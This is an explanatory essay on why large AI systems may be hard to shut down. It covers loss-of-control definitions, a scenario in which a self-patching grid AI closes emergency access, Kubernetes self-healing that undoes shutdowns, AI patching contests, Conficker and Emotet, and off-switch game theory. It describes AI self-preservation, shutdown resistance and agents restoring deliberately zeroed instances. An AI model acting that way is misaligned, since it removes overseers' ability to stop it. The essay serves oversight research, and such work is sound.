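# Whether humans can still shut down large-scale AI systems, and what could prevent it

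## What shutting down a large AI system means, and how it could fail

Shutting down an AI system means ending every running copy of it and preventing any copy from starting again. For a small program on one rented server, that takes a minute. A large system is harder to stop because it runs on many machines in several places, automatic tools restart the parts that fail, and people come to rely on its work. Whether humans can still shut one down therefore depends partly on engineering, and partly on who may give the order and how much harm and expense they will accept.

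### What there is to switch off

An AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. A large model has billions of them. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable chips. Each running copy is called an instance, and one set of weights can run as thousands of instances at once. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system, so that it takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and holds its legitimate controls.

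The chips are mostly in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and network connections. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about AI risk, points out that switching off a phone does not affect the model that answers on it. That model runs in a corporate data centre, and the company earns money from it.

When an engineer ends one process, meaning one running program on one machine, that instance of the model stops but the others keep running, and the software that manages the data centre will often start a replacement. The weights are still on disk, and anyone else who has a copy of them and enough chips can start the model again. If the instance belonged to an agent, its actions may also have effects after it stops. For example, if the agent has already sent orders to forty suppliers, the deliveries will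 still arrive.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the wider activity it is part of. They consider the off switch useful where a model runs on known machines, since an operator can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or cut the power, and that is often enough. But relying on the switch assumes that people notice the danger in time, can trace it to parts within their reach, and can interrupt those parts without causing something worse. These assumptions are less likely to hold when a system spans several companies and feeds its output into other automated systems, though isolation boundaries and coordinated shutdown procedures can help.

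### Oversight, control and loss of control

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, correct it and stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes oversight as a safety layer that people must build deliberately. The paper treats this layer as one part of broader risk management, because human oversight cannot deal with every risk.

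Control is a broader idea than shutdown. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, whoever is in control can set goals and change them later, and has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate systems whose goals fit their own. Shutdown is one possible intervention in that loop. It can fail because an operator who is watching the system closely has no safe way to stop it, or because an operator with a working switch never learns that it is needed.

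Chin and colleagues make two further points that matter for shutdown. First, control is relative to a person or group and to a level. A hospital can lose control of its scheduling software while the vendor still controls it, and a government can keep formal command of a ministry whose daily work it can no longer direct. Second, enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any machine gaining it.

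Definitions of loss of control differ in ways that affect what would count as an emergency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, uses the term for cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or a group of them, any longer, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses it for situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The RAND definition focuses on the failure of oversight and the resulting harm, while the 2026 report's focuses on how hard it would be to regain control.

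Other bodies define loss of control differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which says the risk comes from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found no common definition. Definitions differed on whether they referred to oversight or control, and on whether they implied that the loss is permanent. They instead proposed degrees of loss, from a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily, to a "bounded" loss that they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to a "strict" loss, for which their example is human extinction. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency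 response. With the definition also unsettled, officials facing a system that is hard to stop would first have to argue about how to classify the incident.

The 2026 report's wording is more useful for a question about shutdown because it takes into account how much people would have to sacrifice to regain control. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording covers cases where people know exactly how to stop a system but would have to sacrifice too much to do it, which the 2025 wording arguably excludes.

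The 2026 report concentrates on active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. This requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely these conditions are to occur together, and some consider it implausible. Passive loss of control occurs when society relies so heavily on AI for decisions and important functions that human control gradually weakens. The report discusses this only in a footnote and in part of a separate section on human autonomy.

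The best available grading of the evidence also doesn't address whether people would try to stop a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rates loss of control as "weakly plausible". This rating reflects the quality of the experiments and is explicitly not a probability. The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The paper excludes passive loss of control, so its rating bears only on whether a model might resist people who try to stop it.

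### A scenario: the system that stays on

An AI system can become harder to shut down once it takes over essential work. Suppose AI agents plan the fuel deliveries, spare parts and repair crews for a country's electricity network. They do it well, so the operator lets the old planning office shrink, and the remaining planners lose their skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. One study of one medical task cannot establish how fast planners would lose their skills, but it suggests that the loss can start within months.

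A disruption, such as a war, a large cyberattack or a long outage, then weakens the human supervisors more than it weakens the system. Staff cannot reach their offices, phone lines fail, and the official who could authorise a shutdown is dealing with something else. Such failures can make one another worse. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a communications breakdown hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the breakdown.

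The system keeps operating, as its designers intended. During the emergency its work is worth more than before, and hardly anyone wants it off.

The system also repairs itself. It finds and patches the software flaws that attackers are using to break in, replaces damaged parts, and closes accounts that nobody seems to use. Each change is good security practice. But a patch shuts out everyone who relied on the flaw, including a government team that might have used it to force a stop, and one of the closed accounts may have been the supervisors' emergency access.

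By the end of the crisis, most ways of stopping the system are gone. The old planning office no longer exists, the emergency access does not work, and nobody can say with confidence how many instances are running or where. None of these steps required the AI to be hostile, but a model that tended to resist shutdown, as some have in laboratory experiments, would make every step worse.

Some steps in this scenario have stronger evidence than others. People already rely increasingly on automation at work, but the claim that a system would then close off human access through its own repairs is a projection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) acknowledges that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, though warning signs such as self-preserving behaviour have appeared in experiments and deployed products. The institute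 expects any loss of control to emerge gradually. This is consistent with the scenario, in which the disruption reveals and speeds up a change already under way.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version of the idea is in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano wanted to replace the picture of a single malicious machine that catches its makers by surprise. The essay's first half describes a slow decline, in which institutions use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure (profit, reported crime, stated satisfaction) and people gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they want. In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful and by looking, from the outside, like harmless ones.

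Christiano argued that society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. In his scenario, a few systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failure enlarges the shock, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and those fail too, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. Christiano expected this to happen during a "period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. Catching every small failure early could also make things worse, because people may then never have the medium-sized accident that would alarm them into a serious response.

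In the scenario above, the automation keeps working through the shock, whereas in Christiano's cascade it breaks down. Both scenarios happen during a shock, when dependence on the automation has removed the fallback. Christiano's essay also describes a less dramatic ending that is closer to the scenario above. As armies and bureaucracies automate, leaders may one day find that "despite their nominal authority they don't actually have control". Their orders might have no effect, and any attempt to respond forcefully would have to go through the same automated systems.

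Two years later, Andrew Critch (2021) shifted attention from the systems to the pressures around them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes companies adopting software that automates management. Firms that hold back lose ground, and the automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it. Critch then retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying to adapt, and it ended the same way each time. The essay compares this process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler soon catches up. On this view, shutting down one company or one model would change who does the work without stopping the process.

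In the version with adapting regulators, some people ask for a shutdown. Governments find no way to carry one out short of civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive", so they leave the web running. Critch's account does not fully explain why the web's output turns against human interests. Competition explains why firms automate, but a fully automated firm that served its owners faithfully could compete just as well. The obstacle to shutdown remains even without that explanation, because people who rely on the web for food will oppose switching it off whatever its objectives are.

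Christiano took the argument further in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other option left, and the collective system could stop them from reversing course. He added that almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting AI systems as "people", would not want the change reversed.

Both essays are stories, and Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. Stix and colleagues later described the stories' shared structure more generally. Society drifts into a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control, and then a catalyst triggers it. The catalyst may be a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, or a plain malfunction. They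 think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, but they base this on theoretical argument and don't estimate a probability.

### Unable, unauthorised or unwilling

A system that should be off may stay on because nobody can stop it. People may not know where all the instances are, may have lost access, or may give orders that no longer have an effect, like those of Christiano's generals.

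An AI system may stay on because nobody has the authority to shut it down. The engineers who could do so may not have the right to, and those with the right may disagree, be out of reach, or govern only one of the countries where the system runs. The law can also provide no grounds for a shutdown. In Critch's story, the companies sell cheap and plentiful goods, so regulators who judge firms by consumer welfare under antitrust policy find no harm to act on.

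A system may also stay on because nobody will accept the consequences of shutting it down. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to intervene, but finds it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative to the system. The consequences may be as serious as a public disaster or, for a company, simply lost revenue.

The same article lists six factors that the capacity to intervene depends on. People need the ability to locate the activity, observe it, and isolate its parts, and someone must hold effective authority. The last two factors, how much depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists, determine how disruptive intervening would be. Sienicki and Sienicki write the six factors as inputs to a mathematical function but don't specify the function, so they form a checklist and can't be used to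 calculate a score.

Most research on dangerous AI addresses people's ability to shut a system down, since it covers systems that deceive, copy themselves or resist. But even when a system does none of these things, shutdown can fail because nobody has the authority to order it or because it would cause unacceptable harm. A payroll system with no goals of its own could be impossible to switch off in practice if several million people would go unpaid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial loss of control, where a system works against people, from accidental loss of control, which includes cases where a society is unable to decide collectively to switch its systems off. Making models better behaved would not prevent this political failure and might make it more likely, because people hand more work to systems they trust.

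A society that keeps an AI system running because shutdown would be expensive has made a choice, much as it does by keeping the electricity on, and it has lost nothing as long as that choice remains open. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a sensible test, which is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, whatever right they hold on paper. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions keep it reversible, but they all cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

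These reasons also lead to one another. An operator that finds a shutdown too expensive to carry out will probably find it too expensive to rehearse. After some years without a rehearsal, the people who wrote the procedure have left, nobody knows whether it works, and an operator that was unwilling to shut the system down has become unable to.

### Properties that make a system hard to unplug

Oliver Sourbut wrote the essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* after a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked that question about AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut set aside why a system might want to stay on and listed properties that make any system, living or artificial, hard to stop.

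| Property | The difficulty for someone trying to stop the system | Sourbut's examples outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods, pandemics |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power, or its harmful ends, until too late | Treacherous coups, latent reservoirs of disease |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure, so people must find and disable many parts | The internet, decentralised insurgencies, ant colonies |
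| Dependence | Removing it damages other things that people value | Large banks, energy production, telecoms |
| Defence | It can act against an attempt to stop it, or deter one | Governments, militaries, large companies |
| Expansionism | It replicates, spreads or grows | Invasive species, computer viruses, wildfire |

Enough of any one of these six properties may prevent a shutdown. Robustness, defence and expansionism mostly take away people's ability to act, while rapidity and imperceptibility take away the time they would need to decide. Dependence makes a shutdown more harmful and also divides the people who would have to decide on it, since anyone whose livelihood or comfort it would destroy has a reason to oppose it. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in the title is, and admits that the essay only partly answers this.

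The properties also have different origins. Developers who compete for customers have good commercial reasons to build systems that are robust, fast and hard to do without. They have more mixed feelings about systems that are opaque, defend themselves or spread, and Sourbut expected those traits to come mainly from mistakes, malice or more advanced AI acting on its own incentives. Sourbut thought the first obstacle to unplugging would be dependence, and that the pressure to keep systems running would come perhaps as much from people's emotional attachment to them as from economic need.

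To address dependence, Sourbut suggested avoiding reliance on unproven systems and planning in advance how to relieve the harm if one has to be shut down. But Sourbut wrote that it was unclear how to mitigate robustness. Engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious defect, and they design services to keep running even if someone pulls the power supply from some of the machines.

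## How self-repairing systems keep running after a disruption

In a data centre with tens of thousands of machines, some disk, cable or power unit is broken at any given moment. A service that needed a person to deal with each failure would rarely work properly, so engineers write software that makes the repairs automatically. That software usually can't distinguish a machine that broke from one that was switched off on purpose, so anyone who wants a machine to stay off also has to record that decision where the software will read it.

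### Spare copies, standby sites and automatic scaling

The simplest protection is to run more instances than the work requires. A load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests, checks every few seconds whether each instance still responds. If one stops responding, the load balancer sends that instance's share of the work to the others, and users may not notice.

Failover applies the same idea to whole sites. The operator keeps a second data centre, often in another region, with its own copy of the weights and a recent copy of the data. If the first site stops responding, traffic moves to the second, whether the cause was a fire, a cut cable or an official who turned off the electricity. Some operators have a person decide when to switch, because a false alarm can leave both sites acting as the main one. Services that can't tolerate several minutes of downtime usually switch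 automatically.

Automatic scaling, which adjusts the number of instances to demand, can undo a partial shutdown. Suppose a model runs as 40 instances at each of two sites, and the operator has set a target of 10 requests per second for each instance. If someone cuts off the first site, its traffic moves to the second, where each instance now receives 20 requests per second. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines, multiplies the current number of instances by the ratio of actual to target load. The second site therefore grows to 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80 instances, as many as the two sites ran together before the cut.

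This only works if the second site has enough spare chips. Chips that can run a large model are expensive, and few operators leave many idle. The second site may therefore run out well before it reaches 80, which would slow the service down. Operators also set an upper limit on scaling, mostly to control their bills.

### What happens when an engineer ends one process

Kubernetes keeps a record of what the operator wants running, such as 50 instances of a model, which engineers call the desired state. Programs called controllers repeatedly check this record against what is actually running and act on any difference. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring the room to the temperature someone has set.

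Now suppose an engineer wants to stop the model and tries what would work on a laptop, leaving the desired state at 50.

1. The engineer logs in to one machine and ends the process. A supervising program on that machine finds that the process has exited and starts it again, usually within seconds.
2. The engineer deletes the instance through Kubernetes itself. A controller counts 49 instances against a desired 50 and orders a new one. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?*, a tutorial, stresses that the controller alone does this. Other parts of Kubernetes only store the records or choose a machine.
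3. The scheduler assigns the new instance to a machine with free chips. That machine loads the weights, which can take minutes for a large model, and requests begin to arrive.
4. The engineer cuts the power to a whole rack. On default settings, Kubernetes waits roughly five minutes for the silent machines and then orders replacements elsewhere.

Stopping everything at once, including the controllers, doesn't help for long either. GoLinuxCloud's *Desired State vs Actual State in Kubernetes* explains that controllers act on the current state, not on events. A controller that was down when the instances stopped can therefore still replace them. When it comes back, it finds that none of the desired 50 instances are running and requests 50 new ones. If a flood takes a data centre out for a week, the model will start again once the power and the machines return, without anyone deciding to restart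 it.

An engineer who can edit the record can shut the application down by changing the desired number of instances to zero. The controllers, which would replace the instances if the engineer only ended their processes, then remove all 50 and any stray one that starts under the same record. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler also leaves an application alone once somebody has set it to zero.

Large operators tend to have more than one such record. Many keep a master copy of their configuration in a separate repository, and a tool rewrites the live record to match it whenever the two differ. If that tool runs automatically, an engineer who sets the number of instances in the live record to zero may find 50 running again a few minutes later. The standby site has its own record, and a cloud company that resells the model may have another. A complete shutdown requires changing all of these records,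 starting with the master copy.

An operator may also let its agents edit the desired state so that they can repair outages at night. An agent that finds the number at zero may then put it back to 50, just as it would after a typing error. This can happen because nobody told the agent that the zero was deliberate, or because nobody blocked it from changing the number, even if the model has no wish to survive.

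A disruption can also cut the operator off from the record of the desired state, leaving no working way to change the system's instructions while the model keeps running. If the servers that hold this record fail, Kubernetes leaves the instances running. The supervising program on each machine still restarts any that crash, although nothing can order new ones on other machines. Designers could reverse this default so that instances stop when they lose contact with their controllers. The operator of an electricity network would have good reason to refuse that design, because the failure of a few servers would then take down the whole service.

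### Programs that patch software

Restarting a program doesn't remove a flaw in its code. If attackers can crash or take over an instance through a vulnerability, they can do the same to its replacement until someone writes and installs a patch. For most of the history of computing, people wrote the patches.

The largest public test of whether machines can find and fix software flaws on their own was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the contest from the organisers' database and the finalists' code. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system ran for about 143 hours, with no intervention allowed from the team, and had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, such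 as the network tool Wireshark, and modelled most of them on past flaws. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and about three times as many for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate ones reduced the score.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA describes the final's 68% patching rate as a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18,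 and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to keep searching important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws when the payments ended in March 2026.

Several of these systems could not keep themselves running for six days. The organisers' records show no activity from the second-placed system after the third of seven phases, or from the third-placed system after the fourth. Another produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, exhausted its resources and crashed. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because it was still working after its closest rivals had stopped. These programs could repair other people's code but could not reliably recover from their own failures, a task that restart controllers handle for ordinary software. The scenario in the previous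 section needs a system that does both. An operator could combine the two, though the contest suggests that doing so reliably is a separate engineering problem.

The patches were also less reliable than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, both built on a Claude model from early 2025. Two reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, others changed how the program behaved, and a few introduced new bugs. The finalists mostly did better, but two of them were only 32% and 23% accurate.

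Newer models had similar trouble with harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated recent vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without changing the program's behaviour. The researchers concluded that highly automated patching was more likely to alter a program, add a vulnerability or hide one than to fix the flaw. Six flaws chosen for their difficulty can't support such a general conclusion, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. But the study shows that a patch can pass the tests and still leave the flaw open.

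A bad patch may leave open a way in that the system's own records list as closed, and someone outside could use it to try to force a shutdown. A bad patch also endangers everyone who depends on the system. If software that plans electricity repairs installs its own faulty patches, it may fail unexpectedly, which is worse than a planned shutdown.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic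 benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

The best models can also use such skills across a whole network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measured the ability to break in, but a defender needs much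 the same ability to find the weaknesses that a repair should close.

Fixing flaws has lagged far behind finding them. Since April 2026 Anthropic has used its models to search widely used software for flaws through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard that counts the flaws in open-source software it has reported to maintainers, the people who look after each program, and the flaws they have patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted both counts in May, so they can be compared with the dashboard's later figures.

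| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a published patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, partly because maintainers had more time to deal with the early reports, but the number of unpatched flaws almost tripled.

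*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, counts far fewer fixes: 217, with only 15 added since early September, while total findings grew by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that both come from Anthropic's data. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws have been fixed. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the dashboard leaves out flaws that large partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

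Some of the unpatched reports are not real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check and warns that these may include false alarms. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

Most of the delay comes from people having to check reported flaws and fixes. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to understand each report and test a fix. After that, every organisation that uses the program has to install the new version, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many have.

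The Next Web (2026) reported in August that a person must review and approve every patch from one of Anthropic's scanning programmes before it takes effect. *Claude Security*, Anthropic's page about a product that searches a customer's own code, likewise says the product proposes changes for human review. The system in the scenario, by contrast, patches itself without waiting for anybody.

However, an operator could remove the approval step to reduce the backlog. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't have to persuade a stranger to accept a patch, so it can change its own code, test it and install it on every machine within hours. During a cyberattack, when half the reviewers can't reach the office, automatic approval might seem like the responsible choice.

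### Conficker and Emotet

Years before language models could do either, malicious software closed the security flaw it had used to get in, and came back after a takedown. Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers on its own, appeared in November 2008. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier, and it infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Conficker then closed the flaw in the running system to everything except newer versions of itself, so neither rival criminals nor anyone trying to remove the worm could get in that way. It also interfered with Windows updates and blocked access to security companies' websites.

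Security companies and internet registries took over most of the web addresses from which the worm could fetch instructions. That largely prevented its creators from using it, but two years later it was still on millions of machines. Most of their owners didn't know it was there, though they could have removed it at any time by wiping the disk.

Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. On 27 January 2021 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of its servers. The police then began using those servers to send infected computers a timed update that deleted Emotet on 25 April. Although the shutdown covered both the central servers and the copies on victims' machines, in November 2021 researchers saw a new version of Emotet arriving on computers that another criminal network, TrickBot,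 already controlled.

The police had removed the instances they could reach, but the code still existed, and so did people who wanted it running and had another route to victims' computers. Those people restored Emotet much as a Kubernetes controller replaces deleted instances, but on a larger scale. Emotet is a weaker precedent for an AI system that acts alone, because people decided to bring it back, and a model without such helpers would have to copy itself to new machines. However, an AI system that many people find useful may have plenty of helpers.

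### How much difference fast patching makes

A simple model shows how much the speed of repair matters to responders who have to break in to stop a system. Suppose they find usable flaws at an average rate of λ per week, and that the system closes each flaw a time T after they find it. A flaw is then open now only if they found it within the last T. The model assumes that finds arrive at random, at a steady average rate and independently of one another, so that finding one today makes another tomorrow neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions the number of finds in any period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no finds at all in a period of length T is e^(−λT). The chance that at least one flaw is open at a given moment is therefore

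P = 1 − e^(−λT).

At two finds a week, if closing takes one day, λT is 2/7, or about 0.29, and P is 25%. If closing takes 14 days, λT is 4 and P is 98%. The table covers other rates and closing times.

| Time until a flaw closes | One find every five weeks | Two finds a week | Ten finds a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 day | 3% | 25% | 76% |
| 7 days | 18% | 86% | over 99% |
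| 14 days | 33% | 98% | over 99% |

Only the product of the discovery rate and the repair time matters, so responders can offset faster repair by finding flaws faster. To get back to 98% against a system that closes flaws in a day, they would need to find 28 a week instead of two.

They also need time to use what they find. If getting in and stopping the system takes 12 hours, a flaw that closes after one day helps only responders who start in its first 12 hours, and the 25% falls to 13%. If flaws stay open for 14 days, the same delay makes almost no difference. Responders who can wait do much better than those who must act now. Even if flaws close after one day, there is a 90% chance that at least one will be open at some point in the coming week. A team ready to move at any hour could use it, if the emergency allows a week's wait.

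The Poisson assumption probably overstates the responders' chances of having an open flaw. Flaws turn up in batches, because a new search method often reveals several similar ones. If flaws still averaged two a week but arrived in groups of four, about once a fortnight, and the system closed each group together, the chance of having an open flaw would be 7% if closing took one day and 63% if it took 14 days. The rate may also fall as the system uses up the flaws that are easy to find.

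The closing time, however, may be too pessimistic. The model starts the clock when responders find a flaw, which assumes that the system always learns of it at the same moment. If responders keep the flaw secret, they may be able to use it months later, as long as the system hasn't found it and nobody else has reported it. A system that patches within an hour but is bad at finding flaws would leave these secret flaws unpatched. Recent progress in finding flaws is therefore a greater threat to this strategy than fast patching.

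Evidence from open-source software suggests that flaws still take a long time to fix. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and many of the others had been waiting for more than 14 days. The 45-minute average in DARPA's contest suggests that writing a patch need not take long. The rest of the delay comes from checking and installing the patch, and an operator that trusts its automation could shorten both steps.

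### A flaw is not a control

Only people who have to break in need a software flaw, so a system could fix all its vulnerabilities and still be easy for its operator to stop. An operator with working credentials can log in and set the desired state to zero wherever it is recorded, and the controllers will then shut the system down. A person at the data centre with access to the power switches can also cut the power, because software patches don't affect circuit breakers.

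Good security makes a shutdown harder for anyone who would have to break in to carry it out, such as a government whose order the operator ignores, an operator that has lost its own access, or a response team dealing with a copy on somebody else's machines. Leaving flaws open for emergency shutdowns would still be a mistake, because criminals and hostile states could use them too. Some of those intruders would want to keep the system running under their own control, and anyone who can edit the desired state can switch the system on as well as off.

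In the scenario, closing unused accounts is a bigger worry than patching, because an emergency account may go unused for years. Access can also fail without anyone closing it off. Certificates expire, and a login that sends a code to a mobile phone stops working when the phone network does. The service that checks passwords may run in the data centre that has just flooded. Staff will discover most of these failures only when they try to log in. If an operator's last credentials no longer work and its staff can't reach the switches, it has to break in as an outsider would, and it can't use the flaws that its own system has patched.

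## Testing whether a model will let itself be shut down

An engineer who can set the desired number of instances to zero doesn't need the model to cooperate. The model's behaviour matters when the operator relies on it to stop itself, for example when they message an agent in the middle of a long job and tell it to stop, or when the model can reach the shutdown controls. An agent that repairs outages might undo the shutdown, and one that handles a company's email could mislead or threaten the people deciding whether to stop it. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by a model that prevents or delays its shutdown. Researchers predicted it long before any model was capable enough to be tested for it.

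### Why staying on helps with most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in a single sentence that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. Nobody has to give the robot a wish to survive. Omohundro had taken the example further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), arguing that a robot that expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the owner, because nothing in its chess goal counts against murder.

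In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations. This idea is known as instrumental convergence, and self-preservation is the standard example.

According to the argument, a machine has one reason to stay on, but how much that reason counts depends on its other goals, which may include doing what its owner asks. It's also unclear whether a language model has a final goal as the chess robot does. Training gives it a mixture of habits, and following instructions is one of the strongest.

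### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) restates the robot's three options. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling the switch. It can turn itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can wait and let the human decide whether it should go ahead.

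Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 9.5, because the human stops every harmful action. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains 10 only when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 20 only when the action is bad and the human allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

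0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 9.5%. The more confident the robot is, the lower the human's error rate has to be for waiting to be better. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the error rate has to be below 2%. A robot that is completely certain does worse by waiting if the human ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

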